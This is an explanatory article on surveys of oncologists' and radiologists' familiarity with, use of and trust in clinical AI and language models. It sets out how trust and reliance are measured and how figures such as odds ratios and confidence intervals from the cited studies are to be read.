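# Do oncologists and radiologists trust clinical AI? What surveys show about familiarity, years of practice and everyday use of language models

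## What clinicians are asked when a survey measures trust in AI

Radiologists interpret medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, and write reports that other doctors act on. Oncologists treat cancer with drugs, radiotherapy or surgery. Both now work with artificial intelligence (AI), which here means software that has learned a task from examples, such as recognising a tumour on a scan. Researchers have surveyed both groups about this software since the late 2010s, often to find out whether they trust it. The results depend heavily on how the question is worded.

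A clinical AI tool is software built for a medical task. In radiology the task is typically detection (marking a possible lung nodule), triage (moving a scan with a suspected blood clot to the top of the reading list) or measurement (calculating the volume of a prostate or tumour). For *From resistance to reliance* (2026), Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich who between them had used AI on lung nodules, strokes, mammograms and prostate scans.

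Oncologists encounter a more mixed set of AI tools. Radiotherapy software outlines the tumour and the healthy organs around it so that the clinician can plan where the radiation goes. Clinical decision support offers suggestions about a particular patient's diagnosis or treatment. Both oncologists and radiologists also have access to general large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT, which were not built or approved for medical tasks. Hao, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model integrations in cancer decision-making*, reviewed 56 studies and found that the common uses of LLMs in cancer care were summarising, translating and communicating clinical information.

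Respondents do not always distinguish between these categories. In *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, a survey of Luxembourg's oncologists by Kaddu-Mulindwa, Mao and colleagues (2026), five of the 25 respondents reported using AI for clinical decision support. The researchers did not define that term, and they write that this use was mostly documentation.

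### What each question picks up

Most of the sample questions below come from two studies. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, recruited 28 clinicians, including 17 radiologists and five oncologists, and had them diagnose breast images online in rounds of ten, first alone and then with four versions of an AI tool. The clinicians answered questions before, during and after the task. Li, Xiong and Xu (2024), in *Attitudes and perceptions of Chinese oncologists towards artificial intelligence in healthcare*, surveyed 228 oncologists across China with an online form in 2023.

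| Measure | Meaning | Sample question | Asked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | How well respondents say they know AI | "How familiar are you with Artificial Intelligence systems?" | Rezaeian and colleagues |
| Exposure | Whether they have used a clinical AI tool at work | A list of AI products, from imaging to risk prediction, to tick | Li and colleagues |
| Stated trust | How far they say they trust AI | "How much do you trust the AI suggestion?" | Rezaeian and colleagues |
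| Intention to use | Whether they would use it | "I am willing to use AI if possible" | Li and colleagues |
| Reliance | What they do with the advice | "How much do you agree with the AI suggestion?", then their own diagnosis if they disagree | Rezaeian and colleagues |
| Calibrated trust | Whether trust matches how often the tool is right | "I believe that the AI answers were accurate", for comparison with its real accuracy | Rezaeian and colleagues |

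Familiarity and exposure are different measures. Among Li's oncologists, 88% had used at least one AI product, but only 45% agreed that they knew much about terms such as "machine learning". Exposure can also be hard to measure. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* (2026), a review of Italian attitudes to medical AI, describes a 2024 survey of 232 radiologists in Lombardy in which a quarter were uncertain whether they used AI daily. One plausible reason is that much of this software is built into the scanner or the viewing program.

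The split between trust and reliance comes from research on automation. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), where XAI stands for explainable AI, takes up the definition by Lee and See: trust is an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour. A researcher can measure it without asking about feelings at all, for example by the "weight of advice":

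$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final judgement} - \text{first judgement}}{\text{advice} - \text{first judgement}}$$

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 10%, sees that the AI puts it at 50%, and settles on 30%. The radiologist has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A radiologist who ignores the tool scores 0, and one who adopts its figure scores 1.

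The formula requires a first judgement recorded before the advice appears. Without one, agreement is ambiguous, because a clinician who accepts the suggestion "benign" may have already thought so. This ambiguity weakens the agreement slider that Rezaeian and colleagues class as a behavioural measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) raises a similar problem about attitudes, which is that people may highly trust a system that happens to agree with them without ever having assessed its advice.

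Calibration also depends on how good the tool is. According to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), trusting a system more than it deserves leads to misuse, and trusting it less than it deserves leads to disuse. The breast-image tool had a diagnostic accuracy of 81%. If it did equally well in the experiment, a clinician who accepted all ten suggestions in a round would accept about two wrong ones. A perfectly calibrated clinician would reject those two and accept the other eight. Accepting a machine's wrong advice, or missing something because the machine did not flag it, is called automation bias.

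Researchers measure calibration directly by sorting cases according to whether the AI was right and whether the physician went along with it. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) uses this method and counts a case as trust only if the physician gave the output the highest of three reliance ranks. For one of the two systems, physicians trusted an incorrect output in 49 cases and distrusted a correct one in 5.

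One clinician can therefore score high on one measure and low on another. Stalp, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Physicians’ acceptance of large language model–based clinical decision support tools*, questioned 29 physicians at a women's clinic in Hannover about language-model treatment suggestions in gynaecological cancer, on a scale from 1 (no consent) to 7 (full consent). The median answer was 7 for wanting to test such a system, 6 for using it regularly, 4 for trusting its recommendations in general and 1 for adopting them without checking. A doctor could consistently give all four answers by wanting the tool and intending to check it every time. Conversely, Chupetlovska and colleagues point out that a radiologist may trust a tool personally and still not use it until the hospital has formally validated it.

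### One item, a tick-box or a scale

The quickest way to measure trust is to ask respondents whether they agree with a single statement, such as Li's "I Trust in health AI technology". Each respondent then decides what "health AI technology" covers. The radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich tended to mix the software they had used with software they expected in the future. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75% of 57 acute-care clinicians trusted AI for stable ward patients and 44% for critically ill ones, a difference that a single general item would have hidden.

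Clinicians' trust ratings may depend on whether the question is about AI in general or a specific suggestion. In the experiment on breast images, 28 clinicians rated their trust in the tool's suggestions 0.75 to 0.94 points higher, on a five-point scale, than their trust in AI systems beforehand. Rezaeian and colleagues interpret this as trust growing with use. But the first question was about AI in oncology or radiology generally, and the later ones were about a suggestion on the screen. The change in question alone may have raised the ratings, and the design cannot distinguish this effect from growing trust.

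Yes/no items are even cruder. In Luxembourg, 13 of 25 respondents ticked lack of trust in AI's outputs from a list of barriers, but 21 supported AI as a decision-support tool. At least nine people must have done both, so a report that used only one of these figures would give a very different impression depending on which it chose.

The alternative is a validated multi-item scale, which averages people's ratings of several statements on the same theme into a score. Researchers have tested whether that score behaves as trust should. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Trust in Automation Scale, the most widely used one. Its 12 statements include "The system is deceptive" (reverse-scored), "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system". In the first test, 270 people recruited online each read a short story about an AI application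 that had served its user well or badly. For a medical diagnosis app, the average score was 4.66 out of 7 after the good story and 2.66 after the bad one. The scores also predicted whether people intended to follow the system's recommendations, but no one in that test had a real recommendation to follow. The paper also validates a three-item version for when 12 questions are too many.

The twelfth statement on the scale is "I am familiar with the system", so the trust score already includes familiarity. If a researcher uses the full scale and finds that familiarity is associated with trust, part of that association comes from measuring familiarity twice.

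The data for that validation came from members of the public, not doctors. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) likewise presents an instrument for public users of health advice. TrAAIT (Trust and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Technology) is a scale for clinicians that researchers developed with clinicians at a cancer centre. It measures trust in a specific application that the respondents already use. It divides trust into information credibility, system performance and application value, and it scores acceptance, the willingness to use the application, separately.

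In May 2025 Levy, Stevens and Chimonas gave an adapted 11-question survey to staff at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, who had been trying out Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. Overall trust was 3.74 out of 5, which is about all a single question could have shown. The separate scores were 3.99 for application value, 3.71 for information credibility and 3.51 for system performance. Acceptance was higher, at 4.28, so staff were more willing to use the assistant than to call it reliable. They used it mainly for meeting summaries, slides and e-mail, and the respondents included administrative staff, so the scores are weak evidence about tools that read scans or suggest treatments.

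### The statistics

Most of these questions use a five-point agreement scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Li's trust question received 9, 16, 84, 75 and 44 answers, from the lowest point to the highest, so 52% of respondents agreed, 37% chose the midpoint and 11% disagreed. Researchers often reduce such a scale to two groups. Kaddu-Mulindwa and colleagues counted the top two points as agreement and the other three as "neutral/disagreement". Grouped that way, Li's results would show 52% who trust AI and 48% who do not, although most of the 48% were neutral. If all 84 neutral respondents had chosen "disagree" instead, the 52% would have stayed the same, while the average would have dropped from 3.57 to 3.20.

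A correlation coefficient describes how closely two measures move together, from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no such pattern) to 1 (they rise in step). Among the 28 clinicians in the breast-image experiment, age and years of experience correlated at 0.76, so older participants had mostly practised longer. In a sample this small, a correlation that high makes it hard to tell whether age or experience explains a difference in attitude.

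An odds ratio compares the odds of a trait in two groups. Odds are the number of people with the trait divided by the number without it, so if 40 of 100 radiologists feared that AI would replace them, the odds would be 40/60, or 0.67. *An international survey on AI in radiology in 1,041 radiologists*, from 2019, found an odds ratio of 1.56 for that fear among respondents with basic knowledge of AI, after adjustment for other characteristics. Multiplying the hypothetical 0.67 by 1.56 gives odds of 1.04, or about 51 in 100. That rise from 40 to 51 people is much smaller than a 56% increase. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and one below 1 means the trait is rarer.

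A 95% confidence interval shows how far a figure might be off because of who happened to be in the sample. If researchers drew many random samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. For the five of 25 oncologists (20%), the Luxembourg researchers give an interval of 8.9% to 39.1%. For the odds ratio of 1.56, the interval is 1.10 to 2.21, which excludes 1. The same 2019 survey reports an odds ratio of 11.65 for a positive attitude among those with intermediate knowledge, with an interval of 4.25 to 31.92. This is good evidence that the link exists, but the interval is too wide to estimate its size well.

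The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a link at least as strong as the one in the sample if there were no link in the profession as a whole. For the 1.56 it was 0.01, or one in a hundred. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A high p-value does not prove that there is no link. Men and women in the breast-image experiment did not differ significantly in trust (p = 0.56), but with 17 men and 11 women, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

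### What might drive trust

None of these statistics can correct for flaws in a survey's design. Most of the surveys are cross-sectional, meaning researchers question people only once, so they cannot tell which of two linked things came first. Many use a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach, such as Li's respondents on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. Those who answer may also differ from those who do not, a problem called non-response bias. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, 185 of the 322 Copilot users did not reply.

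Researchers have offered several explanations for why some clinicians trust AI more than others. One is that clinicians who are familiar with the technology, or have worked with it, trust it more because they have seen what it can do. Another is that younger doctors are more open to AI, while those with decades of practice are more wary. A newer idea is that everyday use of language models matters, because someone who drafts letters with ChatGPT may also be more comfortable with software that reads scans. Other researchers think trust depends less on the clinician's background than on how accurate the software is, who validated it, how much time it saves and how ill the patient is.

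## How many oncologists and radiologists use AI, and for what

Two of these explanations depend on which clinical tools or language models clinicians have already used. How many have used AI depends on what counts as use. A radiologist whose software marks lung nodules and an oncologist who asks ChatGPT to shorten a letter to an insurer would both answer "yes" to a question about using AI at work, but only the radiologist's software could affect a diagnosis. Any use of AI at work, use of a language model for paperwork, and use of AI to help decide about a patient are different measures. Among American physicians in early 2026, any use of AI at work was about four times as common as AI-assisted diagnosis.

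### Physicians in general

That comparison comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). "Augmented intelligence" is the association's name for AI. Between 15 January and 2 February 2026, the association asked 1,692 US physicians, with a median of 20 years in practice, which of 17 listed uses of AI were currently part of their practice.

The headline finding of the American Medical Association's survey is that over 80% of physicians use AI at work, about double the 38% of 2023. The exact figure, 81%, combines the 72% of those answering the question who named at least one use with another 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. The association's methods section defines use as naming at least one, so 72% is the better figure. The 81% figure has been repeated more widely, including in The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds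 Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*, written for oncologists, which gives it as the share "using AI in their practices".

The growth in use also depends on which figure is chosen. The headline measure rose by 28 points between 2023 and 2024 and by another 15 points by 2026. The share of physicians who named a use rose by 10 points, from 38% to 48%, and then by 24 points, to 72%. The 2023 headline figure isn't comparable with the later ones because that year's questionnaire had no "unsure" option. The 72% isn't strictly comparable with earlier years either, because the list of uses grew from 15 to 17.

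The most common uses of AI involved text. Summarising medical research and standards of care ranked first at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. It was followed by writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), documenting visits and billing codes (28%), summarising patients' charts (28%) and drafting replies to patients' messages (19%). Assistive diagnosis stood at 17%, up from 12%. Research summaries are hard to classify because a physician may read one out of general interest or for a particular patient. The list also did not separate general chatbots from hospital-approved documentation systems.

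Asked what would speed adoption, 88% of physicians said it was important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and keep monitoring it, and 86% that their practice and its records vendor assure data privacy. Recommendations from colleagues or leaders mattered less. When physicians ranked seven regulatory measures, 31% put clear rules on liability first, more than chose any other measure. Privacy concerned 71% of physicians when a tool came from outside their institution and 42% when it was the institution's own. A personal ChatGPT account is an outside tool, so many physicians who use one for work are probably somewhat uneasy about it.

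The association published no figures for radiologists or oncologists. It did not report AI use by career stage, but it found that 35% of physicians with less than 10 years in practice worried about losing their own skills to AI, compared with 21% of those with more than 30 years.

### Oncologists

The most detailed recent figures on who uses AI in cancer care come from one hospital, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. For *Knowledge and Use of Artificial Intelligence Among Oncology Faculty and Trainees*, Schadler, Klopp and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff there between April and June 2025, recruiting by mass e-mail, in meetings and in person. Of roughly 2,000 faculty and trainees, 227 answered: 146 clinical faculty, 55 research faculty and 26 trainees. Among respondents, 58% used AI several times a month or almost daily, and 15% never used it.

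These figures cover any AI, and the questionnaire was poorly suited to finding clinical use. Its checklist had six tasks, all academic: summarising research, writing academic text, analysing data, fixing code, and making charts or illustrations. Anyone who used AI in patient care had to write that in under "other". Of the 54 people who wrote something there, 22 described e-mails, reference letters, letters to insurers and similar work, and eight described imaging software built into clinical tools. Clinical notes, radiotherapy planning, and decision support or matching patients to trials came up four times each. People tend to write in less than they would tick, so these counts are minimums.

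Schadler and colleagues found that 70% of men were frequent users, compared with 48% of women. The gap remained after they adjusted for age and for whether people did clinical or research work. The adjusted odds ratio for women was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.69), almost the same as the 0.40 calculated from the raw counts. Frequent use did not differ clearly between clinicians and researchers (odds ratio 1.22, interval 0.67 to 2.23).

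Respondents aged 60 and over had lower odds of frequent use than those aged 40 to 59 (adjusted odds ratio 0.29, interval 0.11 to 0.78). This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that a majority in every age group used AI at least several times a month. If 60% of the middle group were frequent users, an odds ratio of 0.29 would put the oldest group at about 30%. Only 21 respondents were 60 or older, so a few answers could change either result. Lower use in the oldest group is plausible, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Age is also only a stand-in for years in practice, which the questionnaire did not cover.

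People who had received more kinds of AI training tended to be more confident in using AI, but the Spearman rank correlation was only 0.29, so the number of training types accounts for about 8% of the variation in the confidence ranking. The differences were larger for confidence in judging whether a data set is representative. Of those with an advanced degree in AI, 92% were confident they could do this, compared with about 70% of those with courses or certificates and 27% of those with no AI training. Confidence in using AI is different from trust in it, since a well-trained doctor may be confident mainly of catching the tool's mistakes. Confident people may also have sought out more training. Training was wanted by 93%, but about half did not know where to find good material.

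Radiation oncologists use a clinical tool far more routinely. Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, gathered 80 answers between July and November 2025 through a medical physics mailing list and a professional meeting in the United States. 37 of the respondents were radiation oncologists and 30 were medical physicists, who check the equipment and the dose calculations. Because the researchers asked what role AI played in the work, this survey comes closest to separating the three kinds of use:

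| Kind of use | Respondents | Share of all 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI | 68 | 85% |
| Consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT for clinical documentation | 8 | 10% |
| AI that informs or drives clinical decisions | 19 | 24% |

Sixty of the 68 users had AI outline tumours or organs on scans. Outlining is a clinical task, and a wrong outline can send radiation to the wrong place. But the software proposes a boundary that someone then checks, and it does not suggest whether or how to treat. That probably explains why 41 of the 68 said they used AI to automate tasks without influencing clinical judgement. Eight more were unsure what role AI played in their decisions. As Sohn and colleagues point out, respondents had chosen to attend a physics meeting or subscribe to a physics list, so the 85% rate of AI use is likely too high for the field.

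A more complete count exists for the United Kingdom, though it covers hospitals rather than doctors. The Royal College of Radiologists, which represents both radiologists and the oncologists who give radiotherapy, published its *2025 clinical oncology workforce census report* in June 2026. The heads of all the country's cancer centres answered the census. AI was used to outline tumours or nearby organs in 81% of centres and to check treatment plans, the next most common use, in 35%. The college's press statement, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, adds that overall use had risen from 63% in 2024 and that 26% of centres used AI to draft reports. Outlining was the only use that most heads said reduced workload, as reported by 76% of those whose centres had it.

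For oncologists who prescribe only drugs and have no use for outlining software, the relevant clinical tool would be decision support, but the evidence on it is thin and contradictory. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that 45% of the Chinese oncologists they surveyed had used AI decision support, including treatment recommendations, and 61% had used imaging AI. Both shares are far higher than any in the American or European surveys. Chinese hospitals may offer more such software, but ticking a product on a list doesn't show how often someone used it. The term "decision support" can also mislead. In Luxembourg, most of the reported decision support turned out to be documentation.

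### Radiologists in three European surveys

On 1 July 2026, 1,164 of the 1,524 medical AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration were for radiology, according to *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a guide for practising radiologists. The guide nevertheless describes clinical adoption as limited.

The European Society of Radiology has surveyed its whole membership by e-mail three times, producing the longest series of figures on how radiologists use AI. *Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology* (Codari, Melazzini and colleagues, 2019) reported the first survey, from late 2018. *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology* (Becker, Kotter and colleagues, 2022) reported the second, and *Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo, Visser and colleagues, 2024) reported the third.

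| | 2018 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members invited | about 24,000 | 27,700 | about 28,000 |
| Completed answers | 675 (2.8%) | 690 (2.5%) | 572 (2.0%) |
| Radiologists among them | 94% | all | 61% |
| Main subject | Expectations for the next 5 to 10 years | Experience with certified tools in routine work | Expectations, current use, language models |
| Hands-on use of clinical AI | 138 (20%) | 276 (40%) | 274 (48%) |

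The apparent rise in AI use in the bottom row comes from two separate surveys, in 2018 and 2024. The society invited everyone afresh each time and collected nothing that could identify a respondent, so no one can know how many people answered both surveys or whether any non-user from 2018 had become a user by 2024. Zanardo and colleagues call the comparison "longitudinal", but that word normally describes a study that follows the same people, which these surveys did not do.

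The three groups also differed in ways that affect the result. In 2024, 15% of respondents were radiographers, who operate the scanners, and another 15% were radiologists in training. The 48% figure covers all respondents. If everyone who was not a fully trained radiologist used AI, the share among the 350 radiologists would be only 15%, and if none of them did, it would be 78%. The true share is surely nearer the middle, but it can't be calculated from the published total. Hands-on experience also varied widely by country. In 2022, 35 of 50 Dutch respondents had it, against 23 of 71 Italians and 3 of 27 Turks, so a few dozen more answers from one country could have noticeably changed the total.

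The surveys also asked different questions. In 2018 and 2024, respondents were asked whether they used AI-based products or services in their clinical practice. The 2022 survey asked about working experience with certified algorithms and told respondents to leave out research and testing. The 2018 and 2024 figures are therefore better to compare. The rise from 20% to 48% is large enough to make growth believable, but the true increase could easily be larger or smaller, particularly since so few of those invited replied each time.

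The 2022 survey is the only one of the three that asked users whether their diagnostic tools were reliable. Of the 276 respondents with hands-on experience of AI, 185 (27% of all respondents) used it for diagnostic tasks, most often to detect or mark findings on a scan. Among those 185, 140 (75.7%) considered the findings reliable, 31 did not, and 14 skipped the question. Excluding those who skipped it, 82% considered the findings reliable.

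Of the 185 diagnostic users, 63 said that someone regularly compared the software's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis, and 56 said the same about the final diagnosis in the patient's record. So at least 77 of the 140 who called their tool reliable had no regular comparison with the radiologist's diagnosis to go on. They may well have been right, since radiologists who use the software every day see many of its errors, but the 75.7% measures users' impressions. Only 13% of all respondents intended to acquire an AI tool, and only 42 of the diagnostic users had seen their workload fall.

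The survey series first covered language models in 2024, when 151 respondents (26%) used them, only 27 of them often. They used them mostly for research or scientific writing (98 respondents) and reviewing literature (80). Seventeen, or 3% of all respondents, used them for screening or diagnosis. Use has very likely grown since early 2024, but radiologists who reported using AI were clearly describing different activities from those who reported using a language model.

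### Department counts and billing records

Estimates from sources other than individual radiologists' own reports vary widely. The highest is from the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which found that 75% of UK radiology departments used AI, up from 69% a year earlier. As in the oncology census, every department's clinical director replied. AI supported image interpretation in 58% of departments and moved urgent scans up the reading list in 26%, while only 11% used it to draft reports. This pattern is the reverse of the one among American physicians in general.

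These percentages are shares of departments, not radiologists. A department with one stroke tool counts as a user even if its breast and bone specialists never open it. Availability also varies across the country, from 38% of health boards in Scotland to every hospital in Northern Ireland. Directors did not always value the software they had. Among those using AI for image interpretation, 13% reported a lower workload and 15% a higher one. One radiologist told the college that AI slowed down stroke reporting because its results had to be checked, were often wrong, and then had to be explained in the report.

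Individual radiologists report lower use, with one exception. Among 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging, about 47% had implemented AI for detecting breast cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* reports that 36% of radiologists in Lombardy used AI daily, 39% did not and a quarter were unsure, so actual daily use was between 36% and 61%. The exception is a network of 20 imaging centres where 91% of radiologists had used AI tools, as Antonopoulos reported for the Radiological Society of North America. A network that has bought AI and made it routine will show high use, so the 91% is better evidence of use where AI is already in place than of how common AI is.

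Billing records count services that someone charged for, so they do not rely on self-report. In the United States, they show billed AI use growing fast from almost nothing. Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* reports an analysis of claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Radiologists submitted 1,507 claims for AI services in 2018 and 53,586 in 2023, of which Medicare paid 17,014. Among privately insured patients, *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counted 335 uses in 2018 and 6,939 in 2023. Over the whole period, AI software appeared in the claims of 8,272 out of about 16 million patients, or one in 1,900.

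Those numbers cover only AI that appears in insurance claims, which is much narrower than all use, so they don't show that the surveys are wrong. About 91% of the AI services that Medicare paid for, and 75% of those in the private claims, were for a single product type, which calculates from a CT scan how far a narrowed heart artery restricts blood flow. Only one of the services that Zhang and colleagues searched for has cancer in its name, a tool that predicts lung cancer. Hospitals can rarely bill separately for other AI tools. The American College of Radiology explains that the fee for reading a scan already includes measuring a lung nodule, so having AI measure it does not qualify for an extra payment. Radiology Business' *Radiology dominates FDA-cleared AI, but reimbursement lags far behind* counts only two full billing codes for newer imaging AI, both for the heart's arteries. Software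 inside a scanner or installed on a hospital's own computers may never appear in claims.

The 20-centre network's AI tools processed nearly 400,000 scans between January 2021 and June 2025, or almost 90,000 a year. That is more than all the AI services that American radiologists billed to Medicare in 2023, so the claims probably miss a lot of AI use.

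## The view that familiarity with clinical AI builds trust

The most common explanation of trust in clinical AI is that clinicians distrust it mainly because they do not know it. If that is right, trust should rise without much further effort as AI tools spread. A radiologist who has never worked with a lung-nodule detector can only guess at its mistakes. After a year with one, the same radiologist has seen it mark nodules that a tired reader would have missed, and has learned which scans it tends to get wrong. Knowledge might help even without hands-on use, because a doctor who understands how software is trained on examples can judge a manufacturer's accuracy figures. Most of the research teams in this section recommend, in some form, teaching clinicians about AI and giving them tools to try, and expect adoption to follow.

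### Knowledge, use and acceptance

The largest survey supporting this view is from China. *Radiology Residents' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,666 radiology residents, 30% of those eligible, between December 2020 and April 2021. About 72% had used AI or related data analysis at work. These residents were more likely than the rest to agree that AI improves diagnosis and reduces errors (odds ratio 1.73). For example, if 65% of the residents without experience agreed, about 76% of those with experience would agree. Residents with experience were also more willing to embrace AI (odds ratio 1.73) and less likely to expect it to reduce demand for radiologists (odds ratio 0.60).

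Chen and colleagues had already adjusted these figures for age, gender, working hours, burnout and many other factors. When they also adjusted for whether residents found AI useful and whether residents expected it to replace radiologists, the link between use and willingness shrank from 1.73 to 1.28. This is roughly what we would expect if hands-on use increased willingness mainly by convincing people that the software helps.

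Newer data from Turkey show a similar link. Eren Güzel and Bozer (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Perspectives Among Turkish Radiologists*, surveyed 244 radiologists between January and March 2025 through a society mailing list and WhatsApp groups. Of these, 60% rated their knowledge of AI as basic and 14% said they had none. Self-rated knowledge correlated with willingness to bring AI into daily work (Spearman correlation 0.64), a strong link for two single survey questions. Knowledge also correlated with having used AI, but less strongly (0.42).

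However, these radiologists rated their own knowledge and willingness on the same form, and nobody tested what they knew. Those who were enthusiastic about AI may have overrated both.

The pattern is less clear in *An international survey on AI in radiology in 1,041 radiologists*. The researchers grouped respondents from 54 countries by how much they said they knew about AI. They counted an attitude as positive only if the respondent answered yes to all four of these questions: whether radiologists should lead AI development, whether they would use AI in the clinic, whether they would like to work on it with data scientists, and whether they planned to learn about it without being required to. About 48% met this standard. The researchers counted respondents as fearing replacement if they answered "yes" or "maybe" when asked whether AI endangers the diagnostic radiologist's job.

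| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Respondents | Odds ratio for fear of replacement (95% interval) | Odds ratio for a positive attitude (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never heard of it | 47 | – | – |
| Only heard of it | 221 | no significant link | 4.78 (1.78–13.32) |
| Basic | 307 | 1.56 (1.10–2.21) | 0.58 (0.41–0.83) |
| Intermediate | 296 | 0.40 (0.20–0.80) | 11.65 (4.25–31.92) |
| Advanced, or working on AI | 168 | 0.43 (0.21–0.90) | 17.65 (6.16–50.54) |

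The figures in the last column do not rise steadily with knowledge, because they drop at basic knowledge. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge puts radiologists off and more of it wins them over. That may be right, but the rows may not all use the same comparison group. The intervals for basic knowledge are too narrow for a comparison with the 47 people who had never heard of AI, while the other intervals are wide enough. If the comparison groups differ, part of the drop could be an artefact. The table more firmly supports the finding that radiologists with intermediate or advanced knowledge were much keener on AI and less afraid of it.

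Neither outcome quite measures trust. One of the four attitude questions is about plans to learn more about AI, so it partly measures the interest that led people to learn about it in the first place. A radiologist may also fear AI because it seems accurate. Of the 401 respondents who feared for the job, 82% expected radiologists' role to change rather than disappear.

### Ratings of the tools themselves

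The Turkish survey also asked people who had used AI whether it was reliable, which is much closer to trust than willingness is. The correlation between their answers and formal training in AI was only 0.175. Squaring it gives a shared variation of about 3%, compared with 41% between knowledge and willingness.

The smaller figure is weak evidence for this contrast. Of the 93 radiologists who had used AI, 84 called it reliable, four very reliable and five unreliable, which leaves little variation for training to explain. If between a quarter and three-quarters of these users had training, the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.4, even if all four "very reliable" answers came from trained users and all five "unreliable" answers from untrained users.

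Eren Güzel and Bozer's p-value of 0.006 also has a problem. It fits a correlation of 0.175 among all 244 respondents, but only the 93 users saw the question. For those 93, the p-value would be about 0.09, which is not significant. The result is therefore equally weak evidence for and against a link.

Among the 93 users, whose approval was nearly unanimous, 25 had tried AI only in research. Forty-one had come across at least one case in which the AI and the radiologist disagreed, and 37 of those 41 said the radiologist's reading was the valid one. These radiologists could call a tool reliable and still favor their own reading in nearly all disagreements.

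Approval is much lower among radiologists who use a tool with a poorer record. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) covers 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, using software that flags bleeding inside the skull. Only 32% agreed that it correctly identified most bleeds, and 18% that it raised acceptably few false alarms. Half trusted it when it agreed with them, but only two of the 65 did when it disagreed. By contrast, 75.7% of those using AI for diagnosis in the 2022 European survey called its findings reliable. All these respondents had used AI, yet their opinions of it ranged from poor to excellent.

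### Users and non-users side by side

Surveys that cover only users of clinical AI cannot show what those users would have thought without the experience. Comparing them with non-users helps a little, but the comparison gives the view less support than its proponents might expect.

*Barriers, Facilitators, and Intention to Use AI for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Kritz, 2026) compared survey answers given in March and April 2023 by 24 Austrian physicians who used AI in breast diagnosis and 22 who did not. Seventeen of the 46 were radiologists and three were oncologists. On a seven-point attitude scale, users scored only 0.02 points lower than comparable non-users (p = 0.94). The uncertainty is about 0.6 points either way, so a large difference is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

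Users did rate their future use of AI as more likely, by 1.29 points (p = 0.01). This result shows little more than that people who use a tool expect to keep using it, so it is weak evidence about trust.

Kritz compared users and non-users who saw similar numbers of benefits in AI, which may hide a real effect. If using AI changes attitudes by showing people its benefits, holding the benefits constant removes that effect. The raw answers suggest that this matters for some benefits and not others. Better patient care was a reason to use AI for 13 of 23 users and 4 of 18 non-users. More accurate diagnosis was a reason for 14 users and 12 non-users, a slightly higher share of the non-users. Three users and two non-users ticked a barrier that combined poor fit with their workflow and limited trust. One user wrote, "I trust AI, but I double-check its suggestions."

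The Polish results are similar. *Perception of Pathologists in Poland of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Ahmed, Brychcy and colleagues, 2023) reports a summer 2022 survey of 68 pathologists, the doctors who diagnose cancer from tissue samples. All who had used AI said they knew about it, compared with 42% of the others. Users were also more satisfied with the speed of AI in diagnosis, though the confidence interval for the odds ratio (1.05 to 20.78) only just excludes 1. The two groups gave similar answers to the remaining statements, including whether AI diagnoses better than people and whether it reduces medical errors. Among users, 93% said they would choose the physician's opinion if their diagnosis differed from the AI's, as did 92% of non-users.

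Ahmed and colleagues could easily have missed moderate differences, because they compared 27 users with 37 non-users and set a strict threshold for significance to account for the many comparisons. They did find a clear difference on legal responsibility. If AI causes a legal problem, 83% of the users thought the physician would be liable, while 56% of the non-users thought the developer would. Perhaps working with the software makes doctors more aware that they sign the diagnosis, which would give them a reason to be more careful, whatever they think of the tool.

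Health Imaging's *Skepticism and optimism*, a news report on a survey of 232 radiologists in Lombardy, reports that just under 40% had worked with AI. About a third of these users considered its contribution decisive, and around 30% were not convinced that it benefited their practice. Yet more than 80% of all respondents agreed that AI would improve several parts of radiologists' work in the future. This gap does not prove that use lowers trust, because one question was about software people have and the other was about software they imagine. Still, optimism among these radiologists did not depend on experience or knowledge. More than a third of the respondents felt badly prepared to use AI, as did 46% of the younger ones.

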